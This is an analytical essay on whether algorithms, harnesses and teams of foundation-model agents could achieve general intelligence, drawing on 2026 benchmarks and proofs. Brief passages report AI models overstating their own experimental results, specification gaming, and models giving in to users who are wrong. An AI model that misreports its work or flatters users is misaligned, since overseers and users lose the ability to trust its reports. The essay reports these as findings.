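1. An object has an indefinite number of uses, and nobody can list them all in advance.
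2. Nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce things from what its designers built in, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover a really new use.
5. General intelligence requires discovering new uses, so no algorithm can have it.

Roli and colleagues conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig." A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a can of paint or wedge a door. You can use an engine block as a paperweight or crack a coconut on one of its corners, but knowing the first use doesn't tell you about the second. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to treat this as more useful than discovering that the block can move to the left.

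They are right that nobody can write a complete list of uses, but a machine doesn't need one. It can suggest a use, try it and see what happens, and what it has already learned can guide its suggestions. A robot whose model has learned that hard, heavy things break brittle ones has good reason to look for something hard and heavy to crack a coconut with. People who crack one this way for the first time presumably rely on similar knowledge.

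Roli and colleagues would say this use wasn't really new, because it was already implicit in what the robot knew. They say much the same about deep learning, because its designers choose the form of the data and the measure of success. But a fixed form of data needn't rule out new content. A camera's number of pixels fixes the set of pictures it can take, yet it can still photograph something nobody has seen before. If "implicit" covers everything a system could work out, then people's discoveries may be implicit in their brains and senses too.

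Another part of the argument is that AI systems only respond to their inputs, while an organism's actions also come from its own history. The forum post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's weights record what it learned in training, and its context records recent events. An agent's harness can also save notes from one job for use in the next. At least some of this seems to count as a history.

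### Acting and being an agent

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, develops the argument about organisms on his own. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that artificial agents are not proper agents, for three reasons:

- **Organisms make themselves.** A cell's chemistry produces its proteins and its membrane, and the membrane keeps conditions right for the chemistry. The cell has to keep this going or die, so it has a goal of its own. People can store, delete and reload a program without making any difference to it.
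- **Organisms have no separate software.** Genes carry instructions for making enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the genes. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different machines.
- **Organisms live in a "large world".** Most of their problems are poorly defined, and their information is scarce or misleading. In an algorithm's "small world", someone has already defined all the variables and what counts as success.

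Much of this may be true, especially the claim that current AI systems have no goals that matter to them. But it is mainly about what these systems are, while most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. In Jaeger's sense, a bacterium swimming towards food is an agent, but a program that could run a hospital would not be, because its goals came from people. Chess programs already beat people without wanting to win. So being an agent in this sense is not enough to do a wide range of human work, and not obviously necessary for it.

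Jaeger connects the two by including the ability to set and adjust one's own goals in general intelligence. His definition has seven parts, which also include using common sense, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new representations. A machine that did every human job as well as people do, but only when asked, would not meet this definition. Someone can define the term this way, but then we can infer much less from the claim that AGI is out of reach about which jobs machines will be able to do.

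The goal requirement is also less clear than it looks. Jaeger says that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. An employee's tasks usually do too, but the employee still works out many smaller goals along the way. Similarly, an AI agent repairing a login page can decide for itself to write a test first. Jaeger would answer that the employee ultimately has their own reasons for working. That difference is important, but it doesn't determine whether an employee or an agent can repair the page.

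Some of his claims are about behaviour, so people can test them without settling whether a machine is an agent. He accepts that algorithms can outdo people at well-defined tasks that take a lot of calculation, such as long mathematical proofs. He says they can't compete with people when a problem is ill-defined, when information is ambiguous, or when someone has to look at a situation in a completely different way.

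Jaeger doesn't rule out every artificial system either. He expects that if anyone creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion to algorithms, and suggest that it might not apply to robots built from living cells.

### Predictions about novelty

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with really new material will show that models can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.) They think much of the apparent progress comes from leaked answers and from developers tailoring models to the tests.

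Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults that models have to repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored above 70% on this benchmark but only about 23% on a newer one with private code, although the newer tasks were also longer and harder. Other problems with the benchmark made scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs.

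Leaked answers can't explain the solution to a previously unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow.

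The checks on the Riemann proof were thorough. According to the Chinese science news site 科学网 (ScienceNet), in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that

- the code states the hypothesis in the library's standard form, which experts had already reviewed
- dozens of researchers could compile it independently, with identical results
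- the theorem it proves is exactly that standard statement
- several independently written checkers accept every step

This is strong evidence against the prediction about new sequences. Claude's training could not have included the proof, because nobody had one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the proof consists of familiar kinds of step in a new order, but so do most human proofs. Their better reply is that mathematics is a logic system, so success there is little evidence that an AI could cope with other people or a changing world. With that reply they would keep their wider theory but give up the prediction as they worded it.

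The proof also bears on an argument by Roli and colleagues, who use mathematics as an example of creativity that no algorithm can have. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. They say the insight that takes a mathematician into the next room "is not algorithmic". If any of the important ideas in the Riemann proof came from Claude, that claim is wrong. But Alpöge is an expert, and some or all of those ideas may have been his. He has not published the version in ordinary mathematical prose, which is more than 250,000 pages long, and the mathematician Terence Tao expects that others will take a long time to absorb the proof.

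Jaeger had already accepted that algorithms could be good at long proofs, so such proofs are weaker evidence against his view. Unfamiliar puzzle games are a better test of it, because the player has to discover what matters. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on them with a suitable harness is some evidence against his view, but the games are much better defined than most real-life situations.

### Where models have fallen short

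Research on AI itself gives the critics better evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

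Other evidence suggests the same. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that mathematical discovery had sped up, but found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. One of these is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives the example of Muon, a new method that people developed during the contest in 2024. It cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

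Part of the reason may be that a model can use a proof assistant to check immediately whether a step is valid. Someone inventing a training method has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and then interpret results that may be partly due to chance. This difference is close to Jaeger's distinction between well-defined and ill-defined problems, though the fit is imperfect because Epoch AI's task had a clear measure of success.

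None of these results looks much like evidence of a fixed barrier. An algorithm that could never find anything new should have achieved none of the improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved some. The kind of contribution models make also seems to be changing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest to train an image classifier, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training run, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

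Epoch AI's comparison with people is also demanding, because it measured the models against a method that had already succeeded and that most human researchers in the field hadn't invented either. A fairer test of whether models match people would give a group of ordinary researchers the same problem and budget.

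## Can joining foundation models together produce general intelligence?

A model that falls short on its own can still be part of something larger. Engineers can give it a memory, a calculator, a program that checks its work, or a team of other models. Many people who accept that AGI is possible in principle doubt that any such arrangement will achieve it. Their argument is roughly this:

1. General intelligence needs some ability that every foundation model lacks.
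2. Joining models together only routes, stores and repeats what the models do.
3. So the whole lacks that ability too, however engineers join the models.

To show that joining foundation models together can't produce general intelligence, one has to identify a single ability that all the models lack. If one model can't see and another can't do arithmetic, the two together might be able to do both.

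### Can a whole do what none of its parts can?

The argument depends on the claim that routing, storing and repeating add nothing. This is false as a general rule about parts and wholes. The output of an electronic logic gate depends only on its inputs at that moment, so a gate has no memory. But two gates connected only by wire can store one bit. If the output of each of two NOR gates, a common type, feeds into the other, the pair stays in whichever state you last put it in.

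Joining parts doesn't always help, though. Switching on an input to an AND gate or an OR gate can never switch its output off. The same is true of every circuit made only of these gates, so no such circuit can act as a NOT gate, which reverses its input. So whether joining parts can supply a missing ability depends on the ability and the parts.

Foundation models already provide one example. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that these models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database. They doubted that one could even convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. A modern harness lets the model call a search tool and a calculator, so the agent can convert the money even if the model is no better at multiplication.

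Marcus, who objects to relying on language models alone, now welcomes this kind of combination. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it combines a language model with ordinary rule-based code, including a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points. He considers this only a starting point, and thinks trustworthy AI will also need explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

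A defender of the argument could answer that the calculator supplied the missing ability, so the whole still does nothing that its parts couldn't. That is fair for arithmetic, but the abilities that critics now say are missing are harder to add as a separate part.

### Learning that lasts

Critics most often object that models normally stop learning after training. Voss, in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, says an AGI must be able to learn incrementally and in real time. A trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed, so the model is like an employee who starts every day as if it were their first. Some critics add that a fixed skill is hardly a skill, because opponents, tools and rules keep changing.

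*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a formula that makes the disagreement clearer:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness stores outside the model, such as notes and records, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If the weights are frozen, only s changes. Critics assume that changing s alone can't amount to real learning, but researchers can test that assumption.

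Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that no model could have met in training. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch gets you promoted and working hard doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row with frozen weights. Some of the results were:

| Player | Average best score | Improvement from first few attempts to last few |
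|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no record of earlier attempts | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, full record of earlier attempts | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the OpenCode harness | 74.5 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness | 80.1 | +23.0 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | +21.6 |
| Best three human players, averaged | 79.1 | +18.9 |

The model weights are the same in the first three rows. Opus 5 got slightly worse without a record of its earlier attempts and improved with one. It improved nearly twice as much in OpenCode, a coding harness that lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results or run a calculation. Only the best human reached a higher peak than Opus 5.5.

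A critic might say that the model could already learn from text in its context window, and the harness only kept the text. But then models don't lack lasting learning in the relevant sense, at least over ten games. The argument fails for this kind of learning whether the harness added the ability or the model already had most of it.

Over months or years, however, the full record gets too long for the context window, so the harness has to summarise or search it, and both can go wrong. In one of the games, where players combine ingredients to make gems, an agent saw a single combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The model Kimi K3 improved more with the raw record than with any of the methods that turned experience into lessons, although the results with Opus 5 were mixed. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Continual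 Learning Bench* that leaving past experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems.

Tests based on real jobs also give mixed results. In *Continual Learning Exam*, each of 120 tasks is a series of five assignments from one job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. These scores understate how often it passed the assignments it reached, because failing one assignment also counts as failing every later one in the task. A system that passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish about 24% of the tasks. The scores also depend on how well the agent could already do the work, so they measure learning imperfectly.

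*Learning on the Job* (2026) comes closer to isolating what an agent learns. Without memory, an agent using the model Mistral Large failed all four attempts at 84 of 97 tasks. With one form of stored feedback, it solved 22 of those 84 but retained only 65% of the solutions it had found. With another form, it found only five new solutions but retained 88% of what it found.

As of late 2026, agents with frozen weights can learn from experience, but unevenly, and they forget some of what they learn. None of these tests shows whether an agent could keep improving for years, as a person does over a career.

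A harness could also collect records of an agent's work and use them to retrain the model, which would change θ as well as s. The main difficulty is that new training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers have known since 1989. A critic might reasonably say that retraining changes the parts instead of joining them, though the distinction would matter little to a company that wanted the result.

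### Learning from few examples

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, the computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel stresses that people can form lasting concepts from a few examples. Today's models train on concepts people have already developed, so they may copy those concepts without acquiring the ability to form them. Spiegel grants that models can be impressive at learning from their context, but he thinks this gets less reliable as tasks become more complex and less like the training data.

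Joining models together seems to help less here. Li and colleagues ran eleven models in the same harness, and their improvement ranged from 9.2 points for GPT-5 Mini to 25.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. The game records suggest that the gains varied because a harness can record what happens, but the model still has to think of a useful experiment. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini in one run kept picking dishes by their position on the menu, while Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next.

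This partly supports the critics, since a memory or a vote doesn't make a poor learner much more efficient. But it doesn't show that every foundation model is a poor learner. Qwen 3.8 Max improved more than the best human player did, although that player improved faster when measured by the slope of a line fitted through all the attempts.

Language models have now produced correct new ideas. Some critics also used to say that none ever had, which would suggest that models hardly generalise at all. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory and a series of solved conjectures in combinatorics, all from ten days in November. A 16-year-old produced some of the combinatorics results on her laptop with a set of AI programs she had put together.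 VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun's main objection is that an agent should be able to predict what its actions will do, and almost none of today's agents can. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A robot with a good world model could work out, without trying it, that pulling the tablecloth would break the glasses.

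Spiegel argues that text can't supply such a model. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. Researchers trained a model on lists of legal Othello moves and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, which some people took as evidence that language models learn how the world works. Spiegel replies that a list of moves fully determines an Othello board, while a description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it. The Othello model also seems to have relied partly on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game.

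Spiegel is equally doubtful about combining separate models of language, vision and movement. Engineers often train a module for each and map their outputs into a shared set of numbers. But one instruction, such as "clear the table", can correspond to many movements, and one photograph can have many good captions. He thinks a "Frankenstein AGI" made this way is extremely unlikely to have coherent concepts. He objects mainly to how engineers join the parts, and suggests uniting them much more deliberately, or using a single system for everything the machine perceives and another for everything it does.

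Since LeCun's lecture, some evidence has emerged that language models can predict the effects of actions in simple settings. When GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote a compact description of each game, including the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this a symbolic world model and feels vindicated by it, but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. These games are far simpler than a kitchen, where objects bend, spill and roll out of sight.

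Even if language models never learn enough about the physical world, other models might. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes work co-authored by LeCun on a world model for robots that adapts while planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. A large world model trained on enough varied video would also count as a foundation model, and engineers could join it to a language model. LeCun's objection is strong against systems made only of language models, but much weaker against joining foundation models in general.

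### Errors that multiply and votes that don't help

Another complaint is that models are too unreliable for long tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that current systems struggle with long chains of reasoning, lack persistent goals, and depend heavily on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. Repetition could help most with reliability, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

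Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the job. Its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the agent repairs every error caught, the error rate falls to 0.1% a step, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. With the checker, the agent could finish a job ten times as long about 37% of the time.

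The checker has to be good at catching the errors this agent makes. If it catches only half of them, perhaps because it runs on the same model and makes some of the same mistakes, the chance of success is about 61%. A check by ordinary code, such as running a program's tests, is less likely to share those mistakes.

Voting depends even more on whether errors are shared. If three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

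0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the two extra models add cost without improving accuracy. Real combinations of models probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if all three fail together on 10% of questions and their remaining errors are independent, the vote is right about 87% of the time.

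Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three models are each right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Voting also can't produce a correct answer that none of the models finds. A checker has a similar limit, because rejecting bad answers doesn't help an agent that never produces a good one.

So repeating and checking can turn an agent that usually fails at a long job into one that usually succeeds, which for most practical purposes is a new ability. But the agent needs some ability to start with, and checking the work has to be easier than doing it, or at least be prone to different mistakes.

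### Services and patchworks

Some researchers think general ability is more likely to come from many limited systems than from one general system. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an early version of this idea, Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as being that even superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating services, each limited to a certain kind of task, than from a single agent. One service might translate documents and another design circuits.

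Drexler's services include one that develops new services. This is an important reply to the argument against joining models together, because the set of parts can grow. If no existing service can read old maps, the system can train one that does. But this gives general ability only if the development services can produce whatever is missing, which might include the kinds of learning that critics say are absent.

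Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call their own version the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. A company as a whole can do things that none of its employees can, and they expect networks of agents to be similar. Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A, which coordinates the work, asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
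2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

The group can produce the report although no member could do so alone. But each step uses a skill that one of the agents already has, so the example shows only that a group can combine its members' skills, not that it can gain a skill they all lack. It is also an illustration rather than an experiment, and a single agent with search, document and coding tools might do the whole job.

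Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have reason to use cheaper specialist models and to pay for good ways to coordinate them. This could explain why people would build such networks even if a single system could do the same work. It is weaker evidence that the networks would become general, since buyers may be happy with a network that covers only the tasks they pay for.

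A patchwork AGI might not have a clear date of arrival. It could develop gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve, across a wide enough range of mental tasks
- the most capable groups handle increasingly complex tasks
- new combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability
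- some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a lot of information

Only the first of these comes close to a test for AGI, and like every definition of AGI, it needs a list of tasks and a pass mark. A stable cluster of agents would not be enough to show general intelligence, because the agents might only process invoices together.

The test is also harder to apply when the network includes people, because almost any group of agents could do what people can do with the help of a capable enough person. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. The VentureBeat account describes nearly the reverse, with people setting the agenda.

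Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models mathematically how agents might specialise without anyone assigning roles. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose to go or to wait. If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both wait, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Both waiting isn't stable, because either agent would gain by going instead. Without roles, the equilibrium is for each to go at random half the time, since neither can then gain by changing only its own behaviour. This averages only 2.5, so agents score higher with settled roles. In the model, roles appear once a feedback measure passes 1. The measure rises when agents' reputations last longer and when others can read them more clearly. Patterns in the agents' behaviour can give warning before roles appear. The model makes it plausible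 that a network could organise itself, but its agents only choose between two moves, so it can't show that better organisation would lead to general intelligence.

### A coordination layer

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, agrees with LeCun that language models only do fast, automatic pattern completion, which psychologists call System 1. But Chang thinks they are a necessary part of AGI. What is missing is System 2, the slow and deliberate control of thought, which engineers can build on top in four levels:

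- **Anchoring** uses instructions and examples to pick out the relevant patterns.
- **Verification** checks whether the model's reasoning supports its answer.
- **Persistence** keeps a record of commitments and contradictions, so the system can go back and revise.
- **Governance** coordinates several agents and decides when to answer, revise or decline.

Chang compares a model to an ocean. A net cast without bait brings up the most common fish, and Chang argues that critics mistake this catch for everything the ocean contains.

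One of Chang's experiments used two examples as bait. Asked for 8 − 3, a model normally answers 5. But after seeing "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7", every leading model that Chang tested answered 11, because the examples imply that the minus sign now means addition. The models could already add, so the result is evidence that coordination can redirect an ability, but it is little evidence about whether coordination can create one.

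Chang's comparison with children has the same limit. A four-year-old who has seen animals for years can learn to recognise cats from three or four labelled photographs, but may fail to learn a rarely seen animal even from ten. If a model has no useful patterns for handling wet glass, better coordination won't supply them. Chang accepts that a world model would add to the model's stock of patterns, so LeCun and Chang could both be right, about missing patterns and missing control respectively.

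Chang also says that training models to reason at length only produces a better imitation of deliberate thought. His evidence is that some failures, such as giving in to a user who is wrong, became more common in the GPT-5 series as the models improved. Newer models have replaced that series, and people who reason carefully also sometimes give in to pressure. It is hard to see how a good enough imitation of deliberation would differ from the real thing, except in how often it fails.

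### Evidence that would decide it

To test lasting learning, researchers could give an agent with frozen weights and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job and follow them for a year. If the agent stopped improving after a few weeks with every harness anyone tried, but began improving again when developers retrained the model, the critics would have a good case. If it kept pace with the employees, frozen weights would matter much less than the critics think.

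Changing one part of the system at a time would help test Chang's view against LeCun's. The results would support Chang if better coordination let the same language model handle unfamiliar objects with a robot's hands, or LeCun if only a new model trained on video and touch helped. If each change helped only when engineers also made the other, both would be partly right.

To test the patchwork hypothesis, researchers would need to compare a network of agents with the best single agent, giving both the same money, computing power and tools, and recording everything people contributed. The network would have to succeed at many kinds of mental task at which each of its members fails. If the single agent did equally well, a patchwork AGI might still be possible, but there would be less reason to expect AGI to arrive that way.

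One clear success would refute the argument that joining foundation models cannot produce general intelligence. Failures would be harder to interpret, because a different arrangement might still work. To rule out every arrangement, critics would need to find a limitation that all of them share, just as no circuit made only of AND and OR gates can invert its input. LeCun, Marcus and Spiegel have not identified such a limitation.

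## What do harnesses and teams of agents add, in theory and in tests?

Even if no limitation rules out every way of combining models, the benefit ranges from large to none, depending on the method. A simple harness can let a model solve problems far harder than it could solve in a single answer, but a team of agents can do worse than one of its members working alone. Theory and experiments now give some idea of when to expect each result.

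### What a loop can do that a single pass can't

Suppose a visitor to a town full of one-way streets wants to know whether they can drive from the station to the museum. Their only help is an assistant who can answer one kind of question: "Is there a street directly from this junction to that one?" With a notebook, the visitor can still find out:

1. Write down the station as a place they can reach.
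2. Pick a place from the list and ask about a street from there to every other junction.
3. Add any new junctions to the list.
4. Repeat until the museum appears or there are no places left to try.

This method is called breadth-first search. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses it as a model of a harness. The assistant represents the language model, and the visitor with the notebook represents the harness. For a town with N junctions, the search takes at most N² questions and memory proportional to N. With 1,000 junctions, that is at most a million questions, each requiring only one table lookup.

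Almost all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. These circuits can get wider as the problem grows, but not deeper. Finding routes through one-way streets is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve everything in NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can take in a whole map and answer the route question in one pass correctly for every map, regardless of its training.

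Gai and colleagues prove that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. A chain of 20 symbols, each 0 or 1, has only about a million possible versions, so a wide enough circuit can check them all at once without getting much deeper.

This is another counterexample to the claim that routing, storing and repeating add nothing. But ordinary code could look up the streets as well as run the search, so the theorem is about the power of loops and has little to do with language. It also doesn't cover long chains of thought. A model that writes thousands of words before answering is already running a kind of loop, using its own text as memory.

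The theorem also concerns maps that keep growing. A network can find routes by doubling, working out which junctions are within two streets of each other, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover 1,000 junctions, so a network with enough layers could in principle handle every map of that size.

### Training a model to do without its harness

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to do in one go what it does with a harness. They used a harness called Branching, which runs a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, many times on the same competition mathematics question, then has it write new solutions based on groups of earlier ones. In the largest version, the model writes 64 first attempts and combines them into 16 solutions, then 4, then 1, for a total of 85 calls.

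The model got about 31% of the questions right on its own and 43.6% with the 85 calls. Gai and colleagues then trained a copy of it on records of successful runs to write out the whole process in a single response. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%, a gain less than half as large as the harness's. Adjusting more of the model's weights during training added only 2.2 percentage points, but replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one closed the gap.

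They found the same pattern with tiny models on simpler tasks, such as matching brackets and pushing a box around a grid. More data, longer training and different ways of writing down the records made little difference, but larger models caught up. Longer reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems that took 20 steps, models trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well as the harness, while those trained to write out fewer did worse.

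All this fits the idea that a harness makes up for a lack of size or reasoning steps. But the theorem doesn't directly explain the mathematics result, because nobody has shown that competition questions require the kind of search it covers. Gai and colleagues also ran Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off, which probably left more room for the harness to help. When they tried Branching on QED-Nano, a small model trained to write olympiad proofs, no version with up to seven calls gave a clear improvement, but one with 40 calls did.

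### Why universal computation isn't general intelligence

A language model with a memory can, in principle, compute anything that any computer can. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed this for Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Without the memory, a model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same reply to the same prompt can't do every computation, because it can't keep track of an unlimited amount of information.

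Schuurmans gave a language model a memory that stores pieces of text under labels. A simple program takes a prompt from the memory, sends it to the model, and looks for instructions in the reply, such as storing a 1 and moving one place to the right. The program follows them and fetches the next prompt. The prompts make the model act out a universal Turing machine, which can run any program put on its tape. This machine has 15 internal states and two symbols, so the model has to reply correctly in only 30 situations. The model did so without further training. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the external memory is unnecessary, because a model can use its own growing output instead.

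This doesn't make the model generally intelligent, because somebody still has to write the program. A new laptop with no software is universal too, but it can't translate a letter. In Schuurmans's system, the model only has to give the right response in 30 situations, which a small table could do just as well. To get the system to run a hospital ward, you would first have to find a program that can do it.

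The result answers the objection that language models are too simple a kind of machine to run some algorithm that AGI would need. But it gives no reason to think a model would find that algorithm itself, or could run it in a reasonable time.

### When the harness contains the solution

Some harnesses improve a model's score mainly by doing the work themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, for four tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want. A typical question of this kind is where Anna will look for her keys if Ben moved them while she was out. The strong models saw 195 example questions with answers, and could test and revise their harnesses before Qian and colleagues tried them on the full set of 3,900.

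The best harness raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the improvement came from moving work into ordinary code, sending different types of question to different procedures, and enforcing the right answer format. Encouraging the model to reason for longer helped less. For one of the four tests, the best harnesses found rules sufficient to work out the answers. The remaining mistakes mostly involved beliefs nested several levels deep and working out people's goals.

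GPT-5.4-mini's score rose largely because a stronger model had built knowledge of the tests into the harness, so it would be misleading to say that GPT-5.4-mini had become much better at understanding people. Chollet declines to treat skill as intelligence because built-in knowledge can raise scores in this way. But the two models together did learn useful rules from fairly few examples. Whether that counts as learning by "the agent" depends on whether the agent includes the model that built the harness.

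### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a cleaner example, because its harnesses contain no solutions to the games. Each game takes place on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people were able to solve all the games. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

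In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

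OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced overlong records with a summary, a process called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra itself. It used two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are the scores at each level of reasoning effort, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

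| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

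Both harnesses use the same model and games, so the 37-point difference between the best scores measures how much worse Astra does when it has to rely on its own notes instead of its earlier reasoning. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would probably have similar trouble, even if they took notes.

Preserved reasoning may not explain the whole difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little reasoning to preserve, but the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The adapter's handling of long records probably matters too. Raising the effort also helped much more with the standard harness, perhaps because a model that reasons more can rebuild more of what it has lost.

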